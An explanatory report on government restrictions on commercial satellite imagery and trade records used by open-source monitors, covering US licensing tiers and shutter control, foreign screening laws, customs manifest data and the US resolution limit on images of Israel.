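# Government restrictions on commercial satellite imagery and trade data used for open-source verification

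## How outside monitors get satellite images and trade records

Open-source monitors are people and organisations outside government that check claims about states or companies using information anyone may obtain or buy. They include newsrooms, university groups, human rights organisations and arms-control researchers. Much of their work relies on satellite images, which show what stands or moves on the ground, and trade records, which show what goods crossed a border, in what quantity, and sometimes who sent them to whom. Monitors rarely produce these images or records themselves. They get them from public agencies that give data away and from data vendors, the companies that sell satellite images, customs records, ship positions or company records. Governments run the agencies, license the vendors and buy a good deal from them.

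On 28 February 2026 a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 175 people. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) describes how newsroom teams used satellite images and videos to work out where the missile had come from. Their findings pointed to the United States. The Pentagon at first disputed this, but news organisations later reported that a US military investigation had reached the same conclusion as the newsrooms, although Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, told Congress that the inquiry was still open.

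An agreement between states to limit AI would also need this kind of checking. Monitors could count specialised chips more easily than software or trained models, which anyone with a copy can send over a network or keep on a few drives. Training and running the largest models takes many thousands of these chips, which sit in large data centers with heavy power connections and cooling equipment. Only a few firms make the most advanced chips, and most of those chips cross at least one border before they are used. The buildings show up in satellite images, and the shipments can leave customs records. Outside monitors would look for both because they would be checking a government's own declaration, and intelligence agencies seldom publish what they know.

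### What a satellite image can show

Ground sample distance (GSD) is the width on the ground that one pixel of an image covers, so a smaller figure means more detail. A building 100 metres long and 50 metres wide fills 50 pixels at a GSD of 10 metres and 20,000 pixels at half a metre. An analyst can spot a large new structure at 10 metres, but needs a resolution closer to half a metre to count the trucks parked outside.

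Revisit time is how long it takes before a satellite, or a constellation of satellites, can image the same place again. Each opportunity may not produce a usable image, because someone still has to point the camera at the place and most cameras need a clear sky.

That second condition applies to optical satellites, which record reflected sunlight as an ordinary camera does. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out its own radio pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Software combines the echoes from successive positions along the satellite's path as if one very long antenna had received them, so a small antenna can produce detailed images. The images are grainy, have no natural colour and take practice to read.

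Free images come mainly from two public programmes, the European Union's Copernicus (which runs the Sentinel satellites) and the American Landsat. The Columbia Earth Institute (2021) gave journalists a rule of thumb of about 10 metres per pixel for images from government satellites and about one metre for commercial ones. Commercial satellites now appear to offer finer detail than that.

| Operator and home country | System | Sensor | Finest GSD | Revisit |
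|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet, United States | PlanetScope | optical | 3 m | daily |
| Planet, United States | SkySat, Pelican | optical | 0.5 m | several times a day |
| Vantor (formerly Maxar), United States | WorldView | optical | about 0.3 m | depends on the order |
| BlackSky, United States | BlackSky | optical | under 1 m | depends on the order |
| Satellogic, United States (founded in Argentina) | NewSat | optical | under 1 m | depends on the order |
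| Airbus, France | Pléiades Neo | optical | about 0.3 m | depends on the order |
| ICEYE, Finland | ICEYE | SAR | under 1 m | depends on the order |
| Chang Guang, China | Jilin-1 | optical | under 1 m | depends on the order |
| European Union | Sentinel-1 | SAR | 5 m | 6 days |
| European Union | Sentinel-2 | optical | 10 m | 5 days |
| United States | Landsat 8 and 9 | optical | 30 m (15 m in black and white) | 8 days |

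The Planet figures come from Planet Labs' *Planet Analytic Imagery And Archive*, and the radar resolution comes from NASA. The Vantor figure comes from OnGeo Intelligence, which sells image reports. The six-day figure for Sentinel-1 follows from *Sentinel-1 orbital reconfiguration dates*, a European Space Agency plan under which the two newest satellites took over at the end of June 2026.

Vendors' accounts of their own fleets may not be reliable. Planet advertises "hundreds" of satellites, but the consultant Litwintschik found 97 when he went through the company's public orbit data in September (*Planet Labs' Open Satellite Feed*, 2026). He listed ten SkySats, while Planet Labs' *SkySat* documentation gives fifteen.

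An operator's home country largely determines whose rules bind it, but that country isn't always obvious. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) counts ICEYE among the smaller US providers, presumably because of its American subsidiary, but the parent company is Finnish.

### From the sensor to a published finding

Every US-based operator of commercial imaging satellites has needed a government licence since 1992. The licence includes shutter control, the government's power to stop or limit a satellite's imaging of an area or the release of the images. A state can therefore use licence conditions to restrict imagery before a satellite has photographed anything.

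PlanetScope satellites photograph nearly all the Earth's land every day, which leaves little choice about where to point the cameras. With sharper systems, a customer either tasks the satellite, which means ordering a new image of a chosen place, or buys an existing image from the archive. *The Ultimate Satellite Imagery Guide*, published by the reseller SkyWatch, recommends trying the archive first because it is quicker and cheaper. Monitors also need the archive for "before" pictures, since tasking produces only new images. A "before" picture exists only if an earlier customer ordered it or a satellite that scans everything captured it.

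A government can limit outside monitors' access to satellite images without banning sales, by buying the capacity itself. According to Columbia Journalism Review, in October 2001 the Pentagon bought all the available imaging time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan at high resolution. Governments also routinely reserve capacity. Planet Labs has told investors of an eight-figure, one-year contract that gives a foreign defense and intelligence customer dedicated capacity on satellites already in orbit. Whether such deals crowd out newsrooms depends on how much capacity is left over, which vendors don't publish.

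The satellite sends its data to the ground, and the vendor turns it into usable pictures. The first black-and-white SkySat product is typically ready about two hours after capture. AFP, itself a client of Planet, reports in *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026) that clients normally receive the company's images almost immediately. Between processing and delivery, a government can order or ask the vendor to hold an image, and the vendor may also decide to hold it on its own.

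Many buyers get images from a reseller, such as UP42 in Berlin, instead of the satellite operator. According to UP42's *Planet* page, a newly tasked scene costs at least 29,000 credits, the site's own currency, and the smallest archive order costs 15,000. The archive holds only images more than 30 days old, and UP42 warns that "certain areas are restricted". A reseller must obey its own country's laws as well as the operator's terms, so a second government may be able to restrict sales.

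Customers buy a licence to use a satellite image in certain ways. Geoawesome's *Welcome to the Satellite Hunger Games!* is a first-hand account by a buyer with some twenty years in the industry, who tried more than fifteen platforms and needed about two months to obtain one image and an elevation model. He reports that many licences allow internal use only, and some forbid putting the image online or sharing maps and reports derived from it. Others exclude whole regions or sectors on national security or export-control grounds, so the contract itself carries government restrictions. The ban on publication probably hurts monitors most, since they cannot persuade others with an image they cannot show. News organisations have a partial way round this. A GIJN webinar advised reporters that vendors will sometimes supply detailed images free on request, though this depends on the vendor's goodwill.

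In the last step, an analyst compares dates, matches buildings and roads against photographs or video from the ground, and looks for a second source. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told Columbia Journalism Review that Planet's images were central to documenting the damage at Minab because nobody could get to the site. A state can interfere at this step too by restricting evidence from the ground. Iran, for example, had already blocked most Western media and cut nearly all communications.

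Monitors can get images from free government satellites without a commercial licence, reseller or restrictive contract. But the government owns both the satellite and the archive, so it can slow the release of data or stop funding the mission. The Trump administration has defunded the next Landsat satellite and told NASA to study whether commercial providers could take over.

### From a carrier's filing to a trade database

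Trade records start with the bill of lading, which the carrier issues for each consignment as both a receipt and a contract of carriage. The carrier uses these bills to compile a cargo manifest, which lists the goods, shippers and receivers, and files it with customs. The United States is unusually open with manifests. The U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties* makes public the names and addresses of the importer and shipper, the general character of the cargo, its weight, the vessel, the ports and the country of origin. Congress therefore decides what monitors can learn from manifests, and it did not include the value of the goods.

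The same statute lets the Treasury secretary keep a shipment's details secret after finding that disclosure would probably endanger people or property, and it excludes classified information. *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also lets an importer have its own name and its suppliers' names removed for two years at a time, without showing that publication would harm it. Export manifests reveal less than import manifests because the rule bars anyone from copying the receiver's name, so a person tracing goods out of the United States may learn who sent them but not who bought them.

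US Customs and Border Protection compiles the releasable data every day and sells it at cost, on CD-ROM according to the regulation. Private aggregators then clean up the company names, add estimates and sell access. One of the largest is Panjiva, an S&P service with more than a billion records from 17 countries. The *ImportYeti* guide from Bellingcat, an open-source research group, points investigators to a free alternative that covers sea shipments into the United States since 2015.

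The fullest test of these data is *Bill of Lading Data in International Trade Research* (Flaaen, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2021), by economists at the US Federal Reserve. It found that records for a given day are reasonably complete within two weeks, while official monthly figures come out more than 30 days after the month ends. It also found that in the 2021 import data, a third of records had no identifiable shipper, a sixth had no identifiable receiver, and two thirds had no value. Walmart is mostly missing from the records, except for short periods when it seems to have let its confidentiality requests lapse. Clerical mistakes have exposed other firms. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Improperly Formatted ACE Ocean Manifest Data Resulting in Release of Confidential Data* (2013) warned carriers that typing a street address into the name field was defeating the filter that removes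 confidential names.

For anyone interested in chips, the worst gap is the lack of aircraft manifests. The statute refers to "vessel or aircraft" manifests, but the regulation allows the release of only vessel manifests, and ships carried just under half of US imports by value in 2019. Flaaen and colleagues point out that semiconductors are among the goods more likely to be shipped by air.

### Product codes and mirror statistics

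Official trade statistics add up individual shipments and leave out company names. They sort goods by HS code, an international classification number whose first six digits are the same across customs services. The next edition will have 5,852 six-digit subheadings, according to the World Customs Organization's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028*, but these are still too broad for some purposes. Code 854231 covers electronic processors and controllers in general, so a washing machine's processor and one for training AI can share a code. US manifests don't require an HS code, and software assigns most of the codes in Panjiva's database based on the description of the goods.

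An export from one country is an import into another, so two governments should record each trade. Analysts use the trading partner's records, called mirror statistics, to check or replace a country's own figures. Mirror statistics are the main remedy when a government stops reporting, as Russia did in early 2022. Garcia-Vazquez explains in *Bridging the Global Trade Data Gap with Mirror Data* how analysts estimate the missing country's trade from what its partners declare.

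The two records rarely agree, though. In *Tackling Discrepancies in Trade Data*, Bustos, Jackson and colleagues (2025) looked at all possible pairs of countries in 2010. Both partners had reported for about 31 percent of the pairs, and in nearly two thirds of those the figures differed by more than 25 percent. Freight and insurance explain part of the gap, because importers usually include them in the value and exporters don't. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January are also recorded in different years.

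Goods shipped through third countries can create large gaps between two countries' trade records. In 2016 Canada recorded $48.6 billion of imports from China, while China recorded only $27.3 billion of exports to Canada. UN Statistics Division's *IMTS Bilateral asymmetries* (2019) traces about $20.6 billion of Chinese goods that reached Canada through other countries, four fifths of it through the United States. That is nearly the size of the whole gap, so the gap could have arisen without false reporting. The OECD now publishes trade data that correct for this. OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026) describes how its statisticians reassign re-exports from trading hubs to the countries that made the goods. A mismatch between two countries' records is therefore a reason to look further, but on its own it is weak evidence of smuggling.

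### Five forms of restriction

Governments interfere with these two chains in five main ways. They can limit detail, so that outside monitors get only images with a larger ground sample distance (GSD), as the United States long required for images of Israel, or trade totals without product codes. They can also delay the release of all the material by a period known in advance.

Withholding means keeping existing images or records from some or all customers, for a set time or indefinitely. The line between a delay and withholding is not sharp. In March 2026, Planet delayed the release of its Gulf images by 96 hours. In April, at the US government's request, it announced a hold with no end date, so customers could not know whether they would ever see the images. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet had rolled back its restrictions by early July.

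Some restrictions limit who may buy the material. Export controls and contract terms can exclude a country or a profession, and an exclusive purchase, like the Pentagon's in 2001, excludes every other buyer. Other restrictions end publication, as happened with Russia's trade statistics and China's shipment records. Panjiva has no Chinese records of exports to the United States after March 2018. Trading partners' figures can partly replace missing national statistics, but they seldom include the names of the companies.

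## How licensing law lets governments limit commercial satellites

US satellite operators need a licence from the secretary of commerce, and a company can't avoid this requirement by working through a subsidiary. Congress established the requirement in the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, now a chapter of the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* (2021). The Act requires licensees to preserve national security and observe the country's international obligations, but it doesn't specify how. The secretary of defense determines which conditions national security requires, and the secretary of state determines which conditions are needed to meet international obligations and policies. An office in the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Commerce Department's weather and ocean agency, handles the daily work of licensing.

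A company that breaks its licence risks a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each day of operation, which is small compared with an eight-figure imagery contract. The stronger threat is that Commerce can ask a federal court to suspend the licence and halt operations immediately. If the government demands technical changes to a satellite on security grounds, the Act allows Commerce to require the agency that requested them to reimburse the operator's costs, but not its expected profits. An operator that only had to withhold images could probably claim nothing for the lost sales.

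The Act also entitles any government to a licensee's basic images of that government's territory, on reasonable terms. A state that outside monitors are investigating can therefore ask for the same images they are using.

### The directive that opened the market

The Act alone did not create an industry. The US government had generally not encouraged private satellites that would sell high-quality images, and licence applications piled up while officials argued over policy. President Clinton ended the deadlock on 9 March 1994 by signing the White House's *US Policy on Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities* (1994). His advisers had told him that Russia, France, China and Japan already had space industries and that the American lead was shrinking. The Commerce Department expected a market worth $5 billion to $15 billion by the turn of the century.

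The directive favoured applications for satellites whose images were already on the world market or soon would be. It also reserved shutter control, which let the commerce secretary require a company to limit what it collected or distributed if the defense or state secretary found that national security, international obligations or foreign policy might be at risk. Other conditions made this power usable by requiring licensees to keep a record of a year's tasking for the government to inspect. Licensees also had to use approved encryption and a data format the government could read, so that in a crisis officials could see the images and shut other people out.

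According to a memo to Clinton, the departments disagreed over whether Commerce could still let a company operate once Defense or State had named its conditions, and the directive would leave that dispute unresolved. A late revision let cabinet secretaries appeal to the president. The White House's *U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing Policy* (2003) replaced the directive, but disputes can still go to the president.

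### Three tiers

Before 2020, NOAA and the other agencies negotiated licence conditions privately, and most were permanent. In 2019 NOAA proposed to sort satellites by the risk they posed to national security. Companies objected that almost every commercial system would count as high-risk, and NOAA changed the criterion. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) assigns each system to a tier according to whether customers can already get much the same data elsewhere.

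| Tier | Other sources of substantially the same data | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least one source outside US licensing, such as a foreign company | Nine standard conditions |
| 2 | Only other US licensees | The standard conditions, a duty to obey limited-operations directives, and limits on photographing other spacecraft |
| 3 | None | Everything in Tier 2, plus any temporary conditions written for that system |

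A shutter-control order is formally called a limited-operations directive. Tier 1 operators don't have to obey one. Their standard license conditions are mostly administrative, such as reporting malfunctions within seven days and admitting inspectors at 48 hours' notice, but they also include the separate resolution limit on images of Israel. Operators in the other tiers must be able to carry out a directive at any time, so they must have strong encryption ready and a named person for officials to call.

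The rule defines "substantially the same" data as a market substitute. Commerce compares resolution, revisit time, the colours a sensor records, the time of day at which it passes over, and any restrictions that a foreign government places on the foreign vendor. A French satellite's images could be as sharp as an American one's and still not be a substitute if the French satellite passed over far less often. The data must also be readily and consistently available to someone other than a government, so a foreign spy satellite doesn't move an American company into Tier 1.

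Commerce has seven days to choose a tier once an application is complete. Defense and State can contest the choice, and the dispute can go up to the president. After that, the tier falls when comparable data becomes available from foreign sources, and it rises only if the operator asks for a licence change, for instance to fly a sharper camera. Commerce cannot add a shutter-control condition to a Tier 1 licence on its own initiative. The Act's broad duty to preserve national security does not seem to let it do so either, because the rule ties that duty to the other conditions in the licence.

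Tier 3 gives the Defense and State departments more discretion. They have 21 days to specify temporary conditions for a new kind of system. Commerce must then consider whether the risk is "specific and compelling" and whether a less restrictive measure would be enough, but it has to accept the other departments' determinations on both questions as final, which weakens the test. A temporary condition lasts up to a year from the first usable images, and Commerce may extend it twice. It can last longer than three years only if the secretary of defense or state personally requests an extension.

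### How a limited-operations directive works

If the Pentagon wants US satellite companies to stop showing a port where its ships are loading, it follows a procedure in a 2017 memorandum between the departments, which the rule includes as an appendix. The secretary of defense consults the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and normally State and Commerce too, unless there is no time. The secretary, or an acting secretary, must make the decision personally and describe the security interest at risk. Commerce then notifies the companies immediately. The secretary of state decides in the same way when the concern is foreign policy or international obligations. A foreign government that wanted images withheld would have to persuade one of these two officials.

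A commerce secretary who thinks the order is wrong must still impose it, but can object to the president's national security adviser at the same time. The adviser may try to broker an agreement or refer the matter to the president, with a target of seven working days. In 1994 Commerce formally decided whether to impose limits, so the department with the most interest in a healthy satellite industry now has less authority over them.

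The memorandum says that limits should cover "the smallest area" and last for "the shortest period necessary", and that officials should consider milder measures than a ban, such as a delay, lower image quality or obfuscation. The rule calls the limits temporary, but neither text sets a maximum duration or requires a review after a fixed time. This is odd, since the temporary conditions on a Tier 3 licence lapse after a year unless someone makes a case for keeping them.

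A company that receives a directive has few ways to contest it. The rule gives operators 21 days to appeal to Commerce against listed decisions, such as a refused licence, a tier assignment or a licence condition. Directives aren't listed, and the rule bars appeals to the extent that they involve the conduct of military or foreign affairs, which would cover nearly every directive. The company could disobey and contest the fine, because the Act allows judicial review of penalties, but it would risk its licence and probably its government contracts. It has a better chance of avoiding directives if it acts before a crisis begins. If it can show that a foreign company sells equivalent data, it can argue for a Tier 1 assignment, which would free it from the duty to obey them.

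The government appears never to have used this power. Columbia Journalism Review reported in May 2026 that the government had never formally invoked shutter control, and in April 2026 companies were asked to hold back Middle East images "voluntarily". The rule doesn't require Commerce to publish a directive, so a secret one is conceivable, but the companies would have had to give their customers another explanation for the missing images.

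### Changes since 2020

The first temporary conditions reached their three-year limit on 19 July 2023. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* (2023), NOAA removed 39 of them. It lifted all the temporary conditions on radar satellites that use the X-band, a range of radio frequencies. For certain imaging modes, it reduced the area where operators could not freely collect and sell images to less than one percent of the Earth's surface. A few conditions remained at the request of the defense secretary, who must justify them again each year. The duty to obey shutter control also remained, since it is a standard condition of Tiers 2 and 3.

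NOAA gave no detailed list of the restrictions it lifted, because it writes each set for an individual company (Breaking Defense, 2023). A monitor who can't obtain a certain kind of image may therefore not know whether a licence condition is the reason.

In 2020, licence conditions still limited US companies' radar satellites to a resolution of 50 centimetres, while some foreign competitors sold images at 24 centimetres. Defense Daily's *NOAA Eliminates Certain Restrictions on Commercial Remote Sensing Companies* reported the 2023 removal of some restrictions and included a 16-centimetre radar image taken by the company Umbra.

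As of 6 August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still contained the 2020 text of the licensing rule, although the House Intelligence Committee has asked for a new regulatory plan. PolicyRisk's *Easier Permits for Private Space Cameras Launched* describes a move to online licence applications, which would change the application process but not the licence conditions.

In March 2026, the Office of Space Commerce made a broader proposal. *Space Commerce Certification* (2026) would create a voluntary government approval for new activities such as satellite servicing and manufacturing in orbit. Remote-sensing satellites would not be eligible, because they already have a licensing system. But the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the satellite regulator could accept the new certificate in place of its own interagency review for temporary conditions. This would presumably matter for a satellite-servicing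 spacecraft that also carries a camera capable of imaging the Earth.

### How other countries screen images

Canada comes closest to the American model. Under its Remote Sensing Space Systems Act of 2005, the foreign minister can order an operator to interrupt or restrict its service if there are reasonable grounds to believe that continued service would injure Canada's international relations or conflict with its international obligations. The defence minister can do the same to protect the country's defence or the safety of its forces. Each order must specify how long it lasts, a safeguard that the American procedure lacks.

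Japan's 2016 law on satellite remote-sensing data gives a similar power to the prime minister, who can forbid the supply of data if there is good reason to think its use would harm international peace or Japan's security. The prime minister must specify the ban's scope and period.

Germany's Satellite Data Security Act of 2007 requires vendors to screen each request for data from high-grade satellites, based on how detailed and recent the data is, what area it shows, who wants it and where it will go. If the screening marks a request as sensitive, the vendor needs a permit from the federal export-control office, which considers whether the release would endanger Germany's essential security interests, disturb the peaceful coexistence of nations or seriously harm foreign relations. Screening individual requests is more precise than closing off a whole region, but it could also block a single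 newsroom's order without anyone else noticing.

The French test is broader. The 2008 law on space operations, as passed, requires companies to declare their data business in advance and lets the state restrict it at any time to protect the nation's "fundamental interests", which include defence, foreign policy and international commitments. French law matters to monitors outside France because Airbus sells Pléiades Neo images, which can replace American ones.

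India and China have relied more on fixed limits on image resolution. India's 2011 data policy made images with a resolution of one metre or coarser available to all users and required finer images to be screened to remove sensitive areas. A 2023 policy made IN-SPACe, the agency that oversees private space companies, responsible for authorising high-resolution data. Chinese rules from 2011 barred the public use of images finer than half a metre and prohibited labelling secret sites. Such rules mainly protect a country's own territory and do little for another government that wants to hide its bases.

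### The case for shutter control and the case against it

The security argument for restrictions is that someone with fresh, detailed images of an airfield can count the parked aircraft, choose targets and check afterwards whether a strike hit them. The rule in force before 2020 justified restrictions by the "potential value" of the images to an adversary (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). If only American companies can supply such images, an order to those companies can stop an enemy from buying them. A short delay in releasing images may be enough to protect ships and aircraft, because they move, but a fixed building remains a target long after the delay ends.

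The press objection is that the secretary of defense can block images that might show what the secretary's own forces have done, as the images of the school at Minab did. No judge has to approve the order beforehand. American courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraint, a government ban on publication before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Shutter control largely avoids that obstacle. As Columbia Journalism Review explains, the order goes to a satellite company and not to a publisher, so a First Amendment challenge is hard to bring. The newsroom doesn't get the image, but it has received no order that it could contest.

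This objection is strongest against long or broad orders. A hold of a few days over a small area would hurt daily reporting but leave the evidence intact for later. An open-ended hold could keep the evidence from the public until it no longer mattered, and nothing in the memorandum rules that out.

Satellite companies had a different complaint, that the earlier rules were too restrictive, and it has had more effect on the law. Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, described this complaint in the Office of Space Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership*. In *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), NOAA conceded that the rules had arguably driven some operators to set up abroad, and argued that loosening a limit only after foreign competitors had passed it would leave American companies "no better than tied for first place". The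 results since then are mixed. The Office of Space Commerce's *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs Briefing to ACES* (2024) shows that the number of companies with licences rose from 42 to 54 between 2020 and 2024, but the number of new licences issued each year fell.

### Why foreign supply weakens the tiers

The 2020 rule is based on the premise that restricting American companies achieves little if customers can buy equivalent data elsewhere. NOAA counted roughly 29 non-US systems in 2006. By 2020 it estimated that more than 250 others had since begun operating or were being planned, and over 40 countries besides the United States had imaging satellites. When one of those systems starts selling data equivalent to an American company's, Commerce has grounds to move the American company into Tier 1, where shutter control does not apply. A single foreign vendor can be enough, and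 the US government does not control whether that vendor enters the market.

Tier 2 licences cover American companies that are ahead of foreign ones, and these companies still have to obey directives. The government therefore keeps its control only as long as its companies keep their lead. NOAA's regulators understood this, and according to their 2024 briefing, one informal measure of the new rule's success was to maximise the number of Tier 2 licences. Loosening the companies' licence conditions was partly a way to protect their lead.

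Foreign vendors also answer to governments, so their images may no longer be a real substitute if France or Canada restricts the same area. The 1994 directive told the State Department to work out how to raise mutual restrictions with foreign suppliers. Allies might agree to that in a war they support, but China is less likely to. During the Iran war, the Chinese firm MizarVision published images detailing US military activity, Columbia Journalism Review reports.

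Government control has also weakened unevenly across the market. Airbus offers about the same detail as Vantor, so it is hard to argue that only American companies offer sharp images of a single building. Planet's daily coverage is harder to replace, and the comparison includes revisit time, so a system like Planet's could stay in Tier 2 longer. The government cannot send an American company in Tier 1 a directive to withhold images, so it must ask the company to cooperate or buy the images itself.

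## The US limit on satellite images of Israel

Every US licence for an imaging satellite, including a Tier 1 licence, limits how much detail the company may show of Israel. Congress created this limit in section 1064 of Public Law 104-201, the defense authorization act for 1997. The provision is usually called the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, after two of its Senate sponsors. It allows an agency to license private images of Israel only if they are "no more detailed or precise than satellite imagery of Israel" that commercial sources already offer. A second clause applies the same test to images that the government declassifies or releases.

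The law lets American companies sell images of Israel only as sharp as those that the Commerce Department, acting through NOAA, finds are available from foreign sources. Counting American sources would be circular, because the law already limits what they sell. American companies would never be far behind their competitors if NOAA updated the limit as the market changed, but it stayed at 2 m GSD from 1998 to 2020, and for about eight of those years foreign companies were selling much sharper images.

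### Where the law came from

According to Zerbini and Fradley's *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine*, the dispute began well before the amendment. In 1992 the United Arab Emirates tried to buy an imaging satellite from an American company, but the State Department refused, reportedly in part because of Israeli pressure. Two years later the American company Eyeglass planned a ground station in Riyadh that would have given the Saudi authorities detailed images of the whole region. Members of Congress objected after months of Israeli lobbying, and in May 1995 Eyeglass promised that its satellites would not cover Israel.

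President Clinton had ordered the release of more than 860,000 spy-satellite photographs taken between 1960 and 1972. On 25 June 1996 the Israeli newspaper *Yediot Aharonot* printed one of them, a 1971 picture of the Dimona nuclear reactor, on its front page. Senator Jon Kyl introduced the amendment the next day, arguing that the declassification could unintentionally damage Israel's security.

The Senate's version, which banned the sale of spy-quality images of Israel, passed by voice vote, according to Aviation Week's *Senate provision stops sale of high resolution imagery of Israel*. House and Senate negotiators then softened it, according to Aviation Week's *Conferees water down provision on sale of spy-quality imagery*. Israeli officials had reportedly asked the Clinton administration for a fixed resolution limit of 3 m. The final law instead tied the limit to the market, so it could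 loosen over time.

NOAA initially accepted a limit of 1 m in November 1996, because US officials considered Russia's 2 m film photographs equal in quality to 1 m digital images. In July 1998 the State and Commerce departments decided that 1 m images of Israel were not "readily and reliably" available, and the limit was tightened to 2 m. Images of everywhere else from the American satellite IKONOS were soon on sale at 0.82 m.

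In its 2006 licensing rule, NOAA promised a review at least once a year, with the results published in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. Zerbini and Fradley found no results there, only a brief mention elsewhere of a 2007 review that changed nothing.

### What an analyst can see at each limit

The area of ground each pixel covers grows with the square of the GSD, and so does the loss of detail. A 2 m pixel covers 4 square metres, 25 times the 0.16 square metres covered by a 0.4 m pixel. A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide covers 8.1 square metres, or about 2 pixels at 2 m and about 50 at 0.4 m.

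| Object seen from above | Pixels at 2 m | Pixels at 0.4 m | Pixels at 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, 10 by 10 m | 25 | 625 | about 1,100 |
| Car, 4.5 by 1.8 m | 2 | about 50 | 90 |
| Round pit, 2 m across | under 1 | about 20 | about 35 |
| Standing person, 0.5 by 0.3 m | under 0.1 | about 1 | under 2 |

At a resolution of 2 m, an analyst can follow a new road, a growing settlement or the clearance of a whole city block, but a car covers only two or three pixels and could be mistaken for a shed. At 0.4 m, the analyst can count cars, tell them from trucks and see that part of a house has collapsed. BBC's *Israel-Gaza* reported in 2021 that objects the size of a person were easy to pick out in the newer images, but a person fills only about one pixel, so an analyst would usually need a shadow or a crowd to be confident.

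American satellites often recorded finer detail than the limit allowed, so the companies coarsened the images before selling them. Zerbini and Fradley compare images of two ancient mounds 35 km apart. The image of the mound in Jordan is sharp. The satellite probably recorded the mound at Jericho, in the West Bank, just as sharply, but the public got a version at 2 m resolution.

The two researchers were archaeologists on Endangered Archaeology in the Middle East and North Africa (EAMENA), an Oxford project that records ancient sites mainly from free images on Google Earth and Bing Maps. Across much of the region, those images had an average resolution of about 0.5 m. In Israel and the Palestinian territories, the team could see new buildings and spreading farmland but not the pits that looters dig. A coarsened American image of one Palestinian site, taken in August 2013, shows no pits, but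 a French image of the site taken that November shows scattered round holes.

The 2 m limit also made it harder to measure the damage in Gaza after the wars of 2008–09, 2012 and 2014, according to *Satellite Imagery and the Palestine-Israel Exception*, a commentary from the Palestinian policy network Al-Shabaka. Human Rights Watch could not use high-resolution images of Gaza in its reports, and Zerbini and Fradley think the amendment was the likely reason. But UNOSAT, the United Nations satellite-analysis service, surveyed the 2014 damage with French images at about 0.5 m, so such work was still possible for an organisation that knew it could buy from a foreign operator.

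### The evidence from Oxford

In March 2017 Zerbini and Fradley spent two weeks checking what foreign companies sold and found images of Israel on offer from five systems at resolutions much finer than 2 m.

| System | In orbit since | GSD as sold (as recorded) | Coverage by 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pléiades, France | 2011 | 0.5 m (0.7 m) | all of Israel and Palestine |
| Kompsat-3, South Korea | 2012 | 0.5 m (0.7 m) | all of Israel and Palestine |
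| Deimos-2, Spain | 2014 | 0.75 m (1 m) | 26% of Israel, 44% of the West Bank |
| Kompsat-3A, South Korea | 2015 | 0.4 m (0.55 m) | 6% of Israel, 16% of Palestine |
| TripleSat, Britain and China | 2015 | 0.8 m (1 m) | nearly all of Israel and Palestine |

The two GSD figures differ because software resamples the image into smaller pixels than the sensor recorded. Resampling can make an image easier to read but adds little information, so a "0.4 m" Kompsat-3A image contains less detail than one recorded at that resolution.

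Many sellers did not know what the law allowed. One American retailer first refused to sell the researchers Pléiades images of Palestine, then agreed after unspecified checks. Another insisted it could not supply Pléiades images finer than 2 m, but offered sharper Kompsat-3A images of the same area.

### How NOAA changed its finding

The Oxford work probably didn't start NOAA's review. i24NEWS reported in 2018 that NOAA's advisory committee, in its minutes, credited evidence from two American companies, which had an obvious commercial interest. In *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant*, Fradley (2020) recalls emailing the regulator in March 2017, getting no reply, and learning from the committee's August notes that a review would begin. By May 2018, when the Oxford paper was out, NOAA staff had acknowledged its importance to their evaluation, according to the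 University of Oxford's *Scientists call for ‘open skies’ imagery over Israel and Palestine* (2018).

In October 2018 NOAA concluded that images sharper than 2 m were not readily and consistently available from foreign sources. It did not publish its method. From what critics could learn, its staff had tried to get images through US retailers. Al-Shabaka's *The US Law Restricting Satellite Imagery of Palestine-Israel* called this circular, because the amendment itself prevented such sales. But resellers don't need a US satellite licence, as NOAA's own analyst later pointed out, so they were always free to sell foreign images of Israel at any resolution. Many of them seem to have believed otherwise, and NOAA took their refusals as evidence that the images were not readily available.

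Al-Shabaka's Mimi Kirk repeatedly raised the matter at the advisory committee's meetings, and in June 2019 the committee acknowledged that there would be another review. *Kyl-Bingaman Update* (Brothers, 2020) reports that, for this review, NOAA contacted 16 operators and resellers. Five sold images of Israel sharper than 2 m, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer or none at all. NOAA obtained 12 free samples and had the resolution of each measured twice. The sharpest was 0.4 m, and each sample was less than 10 cm off its advertised resolution.

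NOAA's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020) changed the limit to 0.4 m on 21 July. The new limit covers archived images as well as new ones, so companies could reissue old pictures they had coarsened. The change also affected the amendment's clause on government images, which had kept secret at least a hundred photographs of Israel taken by the KH-7 spy satellite in the 1960s. Their best resolution is about 0.6 m, so the amendment no longer prevents their release, although an agency would still have to decide to release them.

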